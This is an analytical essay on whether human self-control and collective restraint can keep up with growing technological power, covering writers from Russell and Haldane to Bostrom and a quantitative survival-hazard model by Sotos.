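# Can human self-control keep pace with technological power?

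## What does it mean to say that power outruns self-control?

To say that power outruns self-control means that people keep gaining power over the physical world, through tools, fuels, weapons and machines, while their ability to resist tempting but ruinous acts stays the same or improves slowly. If that is true, and if nothing else fills the gap, human psychology limits what a civilization can achieve or survive more tightly than matter, energy or scientific knowledge do. The philosopher Bertrand Russell complained in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that science had not given people more self-control, and statesmen, popes and physicists have since made similar complaints. The complaint combines several separate assertions, some much easier to defend than others.

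### The terms

*Self-Control and Academic Achievement* (Duckworth, Taxer and colleagues, 2019) defines self-control as keeping thoughts, feelings and actions in line with lasting goals when something else is more alluring at that moment. *Self-Control and Grit* (Duckworth and Gross, 2014) gives the example of Duckworth choosing on a Monday morning between editing a student's manuscript and reading celebrity gossip. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* (Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues, 2023) found such conflicts in 33.9 per cent of 41,461 reports from people going about their daily lives, with food, media and sleep among the temptations. A head of government who has a nuclear arsenal and has just been humiliated by a rival would face much the same mental task as Duckworth, but giving in to the impulse could destroy cities.

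Self-control can serve bad ends as well as good ones, and a patient poisoner has plenty of it. It is also only one part of self-regulation, the general term for any agent, human or not, keeping its own conduct within limits it accepts. *The 'Operational' Definition of Self-Control* (Gillebaart, 2018) divides self-regulation into setting a standard, monitoring how far one's conduct departs from it, and "operating", which means acting to close the gap. Gillebaart uses the word self-control only for operating. By her definition, a factory owner who poisons a river because he never measured the outflow has failed at monitoring, and more willpower would not have helped him. She also counts habits and avoidance as self-control, so a shopper who always skips the sweets aisle is exercising it even without effort.

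Collective restraint is a group's capacity to forgo or limit a use of power that some of its members want. A family exercises it by leaving all phones in a drawer during dinner, even though a teenager objects. On the largest scale, no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although the Cold War arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that only nine states have such weapons and partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation work. He also credits luck, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The nuclear record therefore reflects both restraint and the difficulty of building a bomb, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

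A group's restraint depends on more than its members' self-control. Even perfectly disciplined people can race each other into disaster if each expects the others to cheat, and a weak-willed household can keep its drinking under control by locking the drinks cabinet.

Technological capability is the range and size of the physical effects that people or machines can produce. A car gives one person the capability to move more than a tonne of steel at motorway speed. A nuclear arsenal is a capability on a much larger scale. Capability grows when effects get bigger or new kinds of effect become possible. It also grows, less visibly, when more people become able to produce an existing effect.

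### The argument, premise by premise

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Technological capability grows cumulatively: each generation starts from what the last one could do and adds to it.
2. Self-control does not grow in this way, or it grows slowly.
3. The harm that one lapse can do grows with capability.
4. Nothing else makes up the difference.
5. So psychology binds before physics does. A society wrecks itself through its members' minds at a point where matter, energy and knowledge would still have let it go further.

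Researchers who study cultural evolution describe the growth in premise 1 as a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets four conditions for it: someone changes a behaviour or a product, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Even homing pigeons do this to a modest degree. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a bird that knew a route home flew it with a novice, and the novice then flew with a new novice. After five such generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds that flew alone or in unchanging pairs. Human technology goes further because people also combine separate lines of invention, and the share of patents that join two or more earlier patents has risen since 1870. Bostrom adds that a civilization cannot un-invent what it has invented. Skills can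 still be lost. In a model by Joseph Henrich that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, populations that are too small cannot sustain complex skills because copying errors degrade them. That is a small worry for a connected world of billions, and premise 1 is the safest of the four.

The same four conditions are a fair test of premise 2. Duckworth and Gross report that self-control appears to improve from infancy through adulthood as the prefrontal areas of the brain mature, so every child starts with little of it. Children inherit technology such as the steam engine, but not their grandparents' patience. They can still learn their grandparents' methods of restraint, such as keeping sweets out of the house, and Duckworth and Gross think of self-control as a skill that training might improve. The claim that human nature never changes therefore does not settle the premise. Testing it requires evidence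 on whether successive generations have built better methods of restraint on top of the old ones.

Patience and explosive power have no common unit, so saying that one has grown faster than the other means little until premise 3 links them. An angry man who might bruise someone on foot could kill a family with a car. Bostrom takes this to an extreme in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". He imagines that passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Many cities would have been destroyed, even though people's tempers would have been the same as they were in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

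In Bostrom's account, the people who cause the destruction are nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge, and some who just want to see what happens. An extortionist acts on a considered plan. So does a member of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Much of the danger that writers attribute to weak self-control is deliberate malice, which curing impulsiveness would leave unchanged or make more effective. Premise 3 holds for both malice and impulsiveness, but only impulsiveness supports a conclusion about self-control in the strict sense.

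The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which usually gets the least argument. Someone can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion by naming a safeguard that works. Brakes, locks, police forces, treaties and vaccines all limit the damage that a lapse can do without making anyone more patient. Bostrom allows for such safeguards in his hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, devastation at some point becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning a world with limited capacity for preventive policing, limited capacity for global governance, and a wide spread of human motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

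The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the dangerous level of capability is below any limit set by physics. If fuel ran out first, capability would stop growing before it became dangerous. Nuclear weapons already exist, so the assumption seems safe for at least that danger.

### Two senses of "limit"

The slogan that psychology is the narrower limit covers two different outcomes. In one, capability stops growing because people lose the ability to think creatively, or the wish to, as the physicist J. D. Bernal feared in *The Devil* (1929), and the society stagnates. In the other, people can't safely handle the capability they already have, and the society is ruined while it is still productive. Bostrom sets the threshold for ruin at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

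One of these fates can delay another. A population that grew bored with invention would run into the limit on growth, which would put off the next dangerous discovery but leave the old arsenals in place. A deliberate halt to some line of research looks like stagnation from outside, even though it is a success of collective restraint. A slowdown in invention is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its cause.

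The five-step argument assumes in its first premise that power keeps growing, so it supports only the claim that there is a limit to how much power people can hold safely. The view that human minds will stop that growth contradicts the first premise and needs a separate argument.

### Three strengths of the claim

Premise 2 comes in versions of very different strength, and evidence that sinks one can leave another afloat.

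The boldest version of the claim is that self-control has a fixed ceiling. A lasting rise across a whole population would count against it, and there may have been one. In the marshmallow test, a researcher offers a child one treat now or two for waiting. Character Lab's *kids today*, drawing on data in Carlson and colleagues (2018), gives average waits of under five minutes in the 1960s and over seven in the 2000s. If the trend is real, children in the 1960s were not at the ceiling. A defender could reply that the ceiling is higher, but would then have to say where it is. Longer waits also don't guarantee better conduct. The psychologist John Protzko, whose own analysis found a similar rise, told The Psychologist that he doubts risky behaviour will fall, since what matters may be a person's self-control relative to other people's.

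A milder version of the claim accepts that self-control grows but holds that capability grows faster. Evidence that restraint had kept pace over some long period would count against it, but such evidence is hard to find because the two have no common unit. Rufus Pollock, in an essay republished in Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, an online collection of statements on the theme, contrasts people's emotional immaturity with computing power that doubles every 18 months for the same cost. That is growth of about 59 per cent a year, against roughly one per cent a year for the time children wait in the marshmallow test. Comparing these rates proves almost nothing, because a computer twice as fast is not twice as harmful in a moment of temper, and a small average gain in patience might prevent most of the worst lapses or none of them.

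The most important version of the claim for survival is that self-control grows too slowly to offset the hazard, which is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Comparing growth rates doesn't settle this, because restraint could improve more slowly than capability and still be enough, or improve just as fast and fall short. A hazard that kept falling while capability grew would be evidence against this version, but the risk from a steady hazard still accumulates over the centuries. The decades without a nuclear attack since Nagasaki are only weak evidence of a low hazard, because luck could have produced the same record.

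### The "wisdom gap"

Many people now know the argument as the "wisdom gap". The Center for Humane Technology, an American organisation that campaigns on the social effects of technology, defines this as the gap between the growing, interconnected complexity of the world's problems and people's ability to make sense of it. Life Itself defines it as the gap between technological capabilities and the individual and collective capacity to use them well. Better science education might narrow the first gap without affecting the second. Tristan Harris, the Center's co-founder, leaned towards the second definition in March 2026, when he joked on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the world had come to its senses about AI and seen that it was spreading power without matching wisdom and responsibility.

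"Wisdom" combines at least four things: knowledge of how the world works, foresight about what an action will lead to, the motive to avoid harm, and the ability to coordinate with others. A person or group can have some of these without the rest. Szilard had the first three. He saw early what a chain reaction could do and tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish, but he had no way to bind everyone else. An organised army bent on conquest can coordinate but has the wrong motive. The people Life Itself quotes also disagree about what is missing. Martin Luther King blamed moral and spiritual poverty, Barack Obama called for progress in human institutions as well as a moral revolution, and Paul Valéry thought that people's means of action had outstripped their means of understanding. The biologist E. O. Wilson cited both "Stone Age emotions" and "medieval institutions". The Center calls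 the world's biggest problems coordination problems, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the gap in terms of comprehension.

An index of wisdom would have to weight these ingredients, and with different weights the same decade could show the gap widening or closing. There is also a risk of circularity. In a 2020 text quoted by Life Itself, Geoff Mulgan and Rufus Pollock cite the growing crises in climate and mental health as evidence that wisdom has not kept up, but a gap inferred from those crises cannot also explain them. Self-control is a narrower idea and so easier to test, though Gillebaart notes that the number of measures of it easily reaches a hundred.

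### Which questions test which premise

Premise 2 attracts the most questions. One is whether training or upbringing can raise individual self-control, which directly tests the claim that it has a fixed ceiling. Another is whether drugs or genetic changes could make people more restrained, which tests the same claim if human biology can be altered. How quickly people's beliefs and feelings adjust to new powers is relevant to the slower-growth version of the premise. Other questions are whether posthumans (successors altered beyond the present human range) or part-machine minds would govern themselves better, and whether AI systems show more restraint as they become more capable. These test whether premise 2 is true of minds in general or only of human ones.

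Premise 4 depends largely on whether institutions can restrain what individuals cannot. Whether technology weakens self-control or supplies it bears on both premises 2 and 4, since an app can supply restraint by locking a gambler out of betting sites. Premise 3 can be quantified by estimating how fast restraint would have to improve. The history of who argued that the mind is the narrower limit, and on what grounds, is relevant to premise 1 because some of those writers expected invention itself to stall. Step 5 depends on what the evidence as a whole supports.

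## Who argued that the mind is the narrower limit, and on what grounds?

In *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, a talk to a Cambridge discussion club, the biochemist Haldane (1923) considered the complaint that people who have science are like a baby with a box of matches. He thought he had an answer to it. He also thought industry could outlast coal and oil, because windmills could supply the power and liquid hydrogen could store it. If fuel was not the limit, the limit had to lie elsewhere. Russell did not believe Haldane's answer about the matches and wrote *Icarus* in reply, and other British writers joined in within a few years. They looked for the limit in people's minds but disagreed about what those minds lacked.

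### Drives that outlive their use

Russell began by arguing that an animal species that survives for long in a stable environment develops appetites that suit it. Wolves need a strong hunger to keep them hunting because food is hard to find, but their descendants, domestic dogs, over-eat whenever people let them. Biologists now call it evolutionary mismatch when a drive that suited ancestral conditions does harm in new ones. In humans, Russell worried about over-fighting. Industry had made it much easier for people to indulge their love of power and rivalry, and he concluded that industrial society could succeed only if these instincts were artificially curbed.

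The dog example shows that a mismatch can happen, but not that human rivalry is one or that rivalry must beat gentler motives. In *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, the political scientist Rubin (2005) points out that Russell himself gave a counterexample. Early Quaker shopkeepers thought it was a lie to ask more for their goods than they would accept, so they stopped haggling. Customers liked this, which made the shopkeepers rich. Rubin adds that life would be much more terrible than it is if rivalry were as strong as Russell supposed. It is also easier for an owner to keep a dog healthy by measuring out its food than by changing its appetite.

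Russell recognized the need for an owner, and most of *Icarus* is about organization. Telegraphs let a central office give orders at a distance, railways carried troops to places that disobeyed, and cheap printing gave millions the same news. Groups became more disciplined and docile, and almost all of them were national. Russell thought that the men who ran big business cared more about winning than about money. Two rival oil companies could earn more by combining, but that would spoil the contest, just as two football teams would spoil the game if they took turns shooting into each net to score more goals.

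Russell held that science had reduced the influence of private passions on events and increased the power of communities to indulge their collective passions, the strongest of which were hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. His example of a private desire doing good was the French birth rate. As a nation, the French wanted a large population so that they could defeat their enemies, but as parents they wanted small families so that each child would inherit more, and the private desire prevailed. On this account, a country of patient, sober people would be no safer than any other, and might have a better army. It would need collective restraint, and Russell's only solid hope for that was a world government that would begin as a tyranny, perhaps an American one. In his last sentence he wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable. He set no date for the collapse,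 so a century without either collapse or world government is only weak evidence against him.

A century later, Vinn (2024), in *Potential incompatibility of inherited behavior patterns with civilization*, restated the mismatch argument in terms of inherited behaviour patterns, meaning drives that evolved in the wild and may not suit a technological society. He developed it in *How to solve the problem of inherited behavior patterns* (2025). Like Russell, he mostly blames the struggle for dominance, which he ties to the control of energy and other resources. But he also lists drives that few people would call vices. Curiosity can lead people to use a dangerous technology too early. The wish to provide for one's children, or to have a good home, can lead a family to take far more than its share. These additions make the problem harder than it was in *Icarus*, because kinder rulers might start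 fewer wars, but parents would still want more for their families.

Vinn also suggests why such drives don't stop by themselves. In nature, many populations grow more slowly as they get larger because their members get in each other's way or even eat each other. He argues that modern conditions don't trigger these evolved checks properly, so the drives probably have no upper limit.

Most boldly, Vinn applies the argument to every intelligent species in the universe. Each would have evolved before it had technology, so each might carry drives that destroy it soon after it builds advanced machines. Vinn thinks this could partly explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilizations in so large a galaxy. But the lack of signs is poor evidence for his idea, because people would also find none if life were rare, or if civilizations were common but hard to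 detect.

The weakest part of Vinn's case is his claim that culture cannot restrain the drives. He himself calls culture the main control on human social instincts, and notes that people are exceptionally cooperative compared with most other animals. He also cites Joseph Henrich's account of how the medieval Church enforced lifelong monogamy, a break with the polygynous societies of antiquity. If Henrich is right, an institution changed how people mated without altering their genes. Vinn still judges religion and culture too weak to prevent collapse, but gives no measure of how strong they would have to be.

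He also warns that the sex drive can lead to overpopulation. Russell had already seen in 1924 that contraception might halt or even reverse population growth. Contraception breaks the link between the drive and overpopulation without changing the drive itself, an option that the mismatch argument tends to overlook. Inherited drives are also not rigid. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* notes that many behaviours combine an inherited motive with learned refinements, so a bird born to build one form of nest may still learn to adapt it to unfamiliar sites and materials. Vinn hopes that genetic engineering will eventually remove the worst drives. In *Humanity’s ancient tribalism is causing its modern problems*, the anthropologist Whitehouse accepts the mismatch but argues that people should harness their tribal psychology, which once helped them cooperate on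 a larger scale, rather than try to erase it.

### Whether morals catch up

Haldane's answer to the complaint about the matches was, in effect, that the baby learns by getting burnt. Idealists had called for an end to war for thousands of years, but people kept fighting as long as they had any alternative to peace. Then chemists and aviation pioneers made war so destructive that governments set up the League of Nations. From this case, Haldane concluded that applied science makes an injustice worse until ordinary people can't bear it and put an end to it. He expected people to learn more from the next war than from the last, because the fiercest nationalists of 1914 to 1918 had stayed well behind the front line, and next time nobody would be behind it.

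Haldane also argued that morals *should* change as power grows. He held that virtues lie between two extremes, so whether an action is good depends partly on how much people can do. Resignation to an epidemic was a religious virtue when no one could stop the disease, but it became an offence once people understood hygiene. Patriotism, once admirable, became a menace as weapons grew more powerful. He thought even disgust adapts, and imagined how indecent it must have seemed at first to drink cow's milk, which people now find entirely natural.

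Rubin objects that Haldane offers no evidence that anyone was ever revolted by milk. His more important objection is that if morals simply follow power, nobody has a standard for calling the new morals better than the old. A society that had grown used to some horror would, by its own standards, have adjusted well.

The greater difficulty for survival is that people can learn from a disaster only if enough of them live through it. Haldane admitted that another world war might make world organization impossible, but replied that humanity would then have to wait a couple of thousand years for its next chance, a negligible time to a student of geology. The League of Nations failed, and governments founded the United Nations after a second world war that killed tens of millions of people. This is roughly the pattern he predicted, though it still hasn't produced the world state he hoped for. He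 never claimed that the process was sure to succeed, and said the prospect was hopeful only if people could adjust their morality to their powers.

In *Tantalus or The Future of Man*, Schiller (1924), an Oxford philosopher who had read both Haldane and Russell, argued that self-control might not keep pace with technological power. He held that human beings stopped improving biologically about thirty thousand years ago, in the middle of the Old Stone Age, but that their social memory has grown since then. Every baby is born as ignorant as a Stone Age baby, but speech lets it learn the customs of its group, and writing lets it learn whatever earlier generations thought worth recording. Institutions such as schools and churches also pass on this knowledge. Power over nature can therefore increase from one generation to the next while human temperament stays the same.

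People can hand down methods of restraint too, and Schiller half admitted this. He thought that social institutions normally keep the savage in people under control, until something upsets the established order. He also allowed that city life had made people slightly tamer, because those who could not stand the crowding had fled to the wilds or eliminated themselves, for instance by committing murder. He countered with the atrocities of the previous fifty years, including those of the Russian Revolution. These show that modern people can behave as badly as their ancestors, but not whether they do so as often.

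Schiller also replied to the alarmists who thought the danger was new. He wrote that humanity had always known enough to wreck itself and, by chance or providence, had always known how to avoid it. The reply is comforting but weak. Any species that can look back on its history will find that it has survived so far, however great the risks were. It is also doubtful that people always had the means to destroy humanity. A Stone Age tribe could have destroyed itself and perhaps its neighbours, but not people on another continent. Schiller himself conceded most of the point later in the book, where he wrote that science had armed the old savage and turned a merely outdated fighting instinct into a deadly danger.

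Part of Schiller's case is eugenic and rests on biology that scientists have discarded. He believed that hereditary ability collected in the upper classes, that these classes had too few children, and that poor people whom he called feeble-minded had too many, so that civilization was breeding out its talent. He complained that medicine and charity kept weak babies alive. But social rank depends heavily on wealth, schooling and luck, and does not measure hereditary worth. As evidence that people had already declined, he said that Stone Age Cro-Magnons were taller and had larger brains than modern Europeans, but we can infer almost nothing about their abilities from that. Haldane and Russell shared some of these assumptions, although Russell feared that officials would end up sterilizing rebels. Schiller made eugenics his main remedy, but his distinction between slow biological inheritance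 and fast cultural inheritance does not depend on it.

### When invention itself stalls

Schiller doubted that even knowledge was safe. He thought that institutions become clogged with the by-products of their own work, and that professors protect their authority by becoming too technical for anyone to criticize. He blamed economists for retreating into mathematics, which left the politicians who wrote the peace treaties of 1919 unable to follow an economic argument. He argued that invention would stall if every subject went the same way.

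Bernal worked out this possibility in more detail in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He named three obstacles to human progress: the inorganic forces of nature (the world), the structure of the body (the flesh), and people's own desires and confusions (the devil). He thought the devil was the hardest to deal with, partly because people can't see what is inside themselves, and psychology had got hardly further than physics had in Aristotle's time. His other reason was that progress against the world and the flesh depends on dealing with the devil first. Any project to leave the planet or rebuild the body needs someone to want it and think it through, whatever materials are available. This is the most direct ground in these books for calling the mind the *narrower* limit, because it would hold even if people were perfectly peaceful.

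Bernal first considered whether people's intellectual capacity might fall short. Scientists were becoming so specialized that they no longer knew what was going on in neighbouring fields, and he compared them to an army that has advanced too fast for its communications. Large planned projects might cost researchers their originality. Scientific problems might also get harder faster than education could produce people able to solve them. He thought better ways of sharing knowledge and work would deal with the first two difficulties. His only answer to the third was a guess, based on past experience, that nature is never as complicated as it looks.

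Bernal worried more that people would lose the desire to do scientific and artistic work. He took from the psychology of his day the idea that such work is an outlet for primitive desires that people cannot satisfy. If a better psychology taught them to satisfy those desires directly, they might settle into a pleasant life of eating, love-making and dancing, and never invent anything again. Or they might lose only the inner conflicts that hold them back, and both live more fully and think better. Bernal favoured this outcome and thought that Freud's recent work supported it. His fear depends on the assumption that creative energy comes from frustration, and he gave no evidence that contented people invent less.

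Bernal argued that even if the desire for progress lasted, it would have to overcome the hatred that machines arouse. He thought that the faster the environment changes, the less each person's mind can adapt and the more violent the emotional reaction. But the same changes give more and more power to the people who bring them about, whom he called the mechanists. Up to his own time, the mechanists had always won. They would lose if the emotional reaction of the mass of people began to grow faster than the mechanists' power. He thought a crisis in industrial society could cause this, most likely because people had failed to make the social adjustments that machines required.

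The model is clear, but Bernal gave no way to measure either the reaction or the power. The mechanists' past victories are a poor guide to when they might lose, because they would have won every contest before their first defeat. Bernal also assumed that such a defeat would be a step backwards, although he conceded that his opponents might be as right as he was. He mentioned that the conflict could instead end with humanity splitting into two kinds, one perfecting ordinary human life and the other going beyond it.

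### Acts too large to picture

After Hiroshima, the philosopher Günther Anders argued that people had lost the ability to imagine what they were doing. In *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956 and first published in English translation in December 2025, Anders (2025) called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan in Greek myth who gave people fire. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, explains it as the gap between what people can produce with the help of technology and what they can imagine of its effects. Anders observed that utopians have the opposite problem of being unable to make what they imagine. He also saw similar gaps between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience.

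His extreme case was the atomic bomb. Most people can picture one death and grieve over it, but nobody can picture a hundred thousand deaths or feel a hundred thousand times the grief. An airman who releases a bomb from a great height may be calm, obedient and free of temptation, so he has nothing to resist through self-control in the strict sense. In Gillebaart's terms, he has failed at monitoring. This explains how people who hate no one can do enormous harm, which Russell's bundle of passions leaves out.

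Anders wrote to Claude Eatherly, who had served in the American unit that dropped the atomic bombs. He told Eatherly that his task was to stretch his imagination and feelings until he could grasp the enormity of what he had done, and then accept or reject it. Anders exaggerated on purpose because he thought people were too blind to notice a moderate warning. That makes his thesis hard to state precisely, especially since he never specified how much imagination would be enough. Szilard's failure to stop his fellow physicists also shows that imagination is not enough by itself. Interest in Anders has still grown, and Against the Current (2026), reviewing the translation, reports that readers now treat him as a fundamental thinker for the present.

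### What each writer thought was missing

Russell names self-control first in his closing complaint, but his argument depends more on kindliness, by which he meant the sum of people's generous impulses. He thought only kindliness could save the world, and he doubted that unkind people would ever choose to produce it. Someone can easily have self-control without kindliness, as a patient poisoner does. Vinn is closer to asking for self-control, since he wants drives that stop before they do damage. Schiller also wanted humans to be tamer. Haldane thought that people's morals were only lagging behind, and that disasters would make them catch up faster.

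Bernal wanted people to keep wanting knowledge and power over nature. If they did so while their hatreds stayed the same, they would reach Russell's catastrophe sooner. Anders wanted people to have more imagination, which might have stopped a decent airman but would not stop a cruel one, since he could enjoy what he imagined.

Each of these shortages would need its own kind of evidence. The marshmallow test might detect a lack of restraint, but a child who waits for the second marshmallow could still be unkind, incurious or unable to imagine a burning city.

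## How fast would restraint have to improve?

Whether people restrain themselves well enough to survive depends on how many could do irreparable damage and how likely each one is to do it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) builds a model from those two numbers. The model applies to any technology that could end a civilization.

### Two numbers

E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) who control a means of ending their civilization. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. Sotos assumes that all actors have the same P, that they act independently, and that the first use ends everything. One actor gets through a year without using it with probability 1 − P. All E actors get through y years with probability

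(1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is the value of y that makes this one half. When P is small, it comes to about 0.7/(EP) years.

Suppose there are 1,000 such actors and P is one in a million. The hazard is then about 0.1 per cent a year, and the median time to disaster is about 693 years. The cumulative chance of disaster still reaches one per cent in about ten years and five per cent in about 51.

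The median is shorter if the technology spreads. If E grows by a fraction r each year, Sotos's formula reduces a median of M years to ln(1 + rM)/r. With growth of 2 per cent a year, 693 years becomes about 135. He warns against using this formula over long periods, with good reason. At 2 per cent a year, 1,000 actors would grow to outnumber today's world population in about 800 years.

The real values are much harder to estimate. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median of at least 1,000 years would then require each leader's P to be below about one in 2,900. For biology, he counted about 180,000 scientists who had each published at least five papers in one broad field over eight years. He treats them as a skilled group from which dangerous actors might one day come, and says that far fewer have the relevant practical experience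 today. He has no measurement of P. He argues that if E reached a million, keeping the chance of disaster to one per cent over ten years would require a P below one in a billion, "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". This puts a number on the claim that there is a psychological limit, but he gives no evidence about human nature to support it.

P also covers much more than self-control, because Sotos includes greed, hatred, gullibility, mental illness, incompetence and equipment that lacks fail-safes. If half of P came from badly designed equipment, perfect self-control would at best halve the hazard.

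### Why keeping pace is not enough

Sotos lets E grow but never lets P fall, so the next step goes beyond his paper. Suppose that E grows at a rate r while P falls at a rate d, and write E0 and P0 for their values today. The hazard after t years is then E0P0 × e^(−(d − r)t). If d is larger than r, the hazard shrinks fast enough for its sum over all future time to be finite:

total future hazard = E0P0/(d − r)

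The chance of never suffering the catastrophe is e raised to the power of minus this total. If there are again 1,000 actors, r is 2 per cent and d is 3 per cent, the total is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so the chance is about 90 per cent.

If restraint improves only as fast as dangerous power spreads (d = r), the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 37 per cent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

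The table assumes that E grows by 2 per cent a year. It shows how much the results depend on the difference between the two rates and on the initial hazard.

| Yearly fall in P | Chance of surviving for ever if the hazard starts at 0.1% | Chance if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 2.5% | 82% | 14% |
| 3% | 90% | 37% |
| 4% | 95% | 61% |

If the hazard is ten times higher, restraint has to outpace technological power by a margin ten times wider. Nobody knows today's hazard to within a factor of ten, so nobody can say precisely how fast restraint has to improve.

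A fall of 3 per cent a year is demanding. P would have to halve every 23 years and be about 20 times lower after a century. We can't convert the longer waits in the marshmallow test into a particular fall in P, and we would need evidence to know whether training or institutions can lower it this quickly. The improvement also has to last. If P stopped falling after 200 years while E kept growing, half the civilizations that had survived until then would be gone about 230 years later.

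E cannot grow for ever, though, because it cannot exceed the number of people and machines able to act. Once E levelled off, any steady percentage fall in P would be enough, but a fall that kept slowing down might not be. For example, if the hazard fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, each doubling of that time would add as much risk as the previous doubling, and the total would grow without limit.

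### The least restrained actor

Actors differ, so Sotos suggests giving each group its own E and P. The yearly hazard is then roughly the sum of every actor's P. Adding one reckless actor with a P of one per cent to the original 1,000 raises the hazard from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent and cuts the median from 693 years to about 63.

Halving the P of the other 1,000 actors would add only about three years to the median. Even if they became perfectly safe, the median would reach only about 69 years. Halving only the reckless actor's P would raise the median to about 115 years. A society could therefore become much more self-controlled on average but hardly any safer. In Sotos's extreme case, someone acquires the technology in order to end civilization. That person's P is 1, so other people's restraint makes no difference.

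Much of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis depends on such people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If a technology let each of them destroy a city, even a very successful campaign that dissuaded half of them would leave more than 4,000 people willing and able to do it.

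Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how much harm one person could do with a future invention, or therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Bostrom treats each power of ten for that number as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the residual's old size and its new one, and a factor of two covers only about three-tenths of a power of ten. That is 10 per cent of the range if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and 5 per cent if it spans six.

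This seems to conflict with Sotos's formula, in which halving everyone's P doubles the median, but the time gained by doubling depends on how high the hazard is to begin with. In the example with 1,000 actors, it adds nearly 700 years. If a million actors each had a P of one in 10,000, they would make about 100 attempts a year, and halving P would raise the median from two and a half days to five. Bostrom is mostly worried about worlds like the second.

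He is more hopeful about dangers that only a few actors can cause. It would help a great deal if two superpowers that each feared a first strike by the other came to regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. While a dangerous technology still needs specialists, employers can also screen the staff who handle it, which might gain several years.

Restraint by most people would be enough to prevent disaster when the damage comes from billions of small acts, as with greenhouse gases. But Bostrom thinks a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income might persuade half the world to do something whose combined effect would be ruinous. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would avert disaster only where the gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

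His argument that restraint by most people cannot be enough is therefore strong for technologies that one person can use alone, but much weaker for technologies that take several people to use.

### What the model assumes

Real actors are not independent. A war scare can raise everyone's P at the same time. If the average P over the years stays the same, this clustering makes survival more likely, because a civilization can end only once. Ten attempts in one year do no more harm than one, but spreading them over ten years puts ten years at risk instead of one. However, a new actor can also add more to the hazard than its own P, because rivals frighten each other. A second nuclear power, for example, gives the first a reason to strike that it did not have before.

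Sotos also says that if P varied around its average, survival would be even less likely, so his figures are a best case. He is right if P differs between actors, although the effect is tiny when every P is small. (The reckless actor shortened the median by raising the total risk. If the others had become safer by the same total amount, the median would hardly have changed.) He is wrong if every actor has the same P and we are unsure what it is. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, for an average of one in a million. The 1,000 actors then have an 82 per cent chance of surviving 2,000 years in the good case and a 2 per cent chance in the bad one, for an average of 42 per cent. If P were known to be exactly one in a million, the chance would be only 14 per cent. Using a single best guess for P therefore makes the forecast too gloomy, although being unsure about P does not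 lower the actual risk.

If we assume that the first use ends everything, people can't learn from painful experience, as Haldane hoped they would. A smaller disaster might shock people into lowering P, but it might also raise P by giving others the idea. Bostrom thinks one such attack would make the next more likely.

Defences matter more than any of this. They lower Sotos's E, because someone whose attack would fail does not control a means of ending civilization. If better defences shrank E by one per cent a year, a civilization starting with the original 1,000 actors would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever, even if their restraint never improved. Bostrom wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first.

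Sotos doubts that defenders can keep up. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, people would be exposed for a million years. Someone also has to build each defence, distribute it and decide to use it in time, and people can make that decision as foolishly as any other. These are reasons to expect gaps in the defence, but they do not show that E must grow.

### Whether wealth buys restraint

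People might also become more careful as they get richer, without any change in their character. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose technology level, A, determines how much it could consume. It consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky processes or by paying for protection. The hazard is

constant × A^α × x^β

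where α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β how strongly sacrifice lowers it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and kept its consumption the same would halve its hazard.

A poor society has little reason to do this, because it badly needs the extra consumption. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it, and it has a more valuable future to lose. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after models in which pollution rises and then falls as economies develop.

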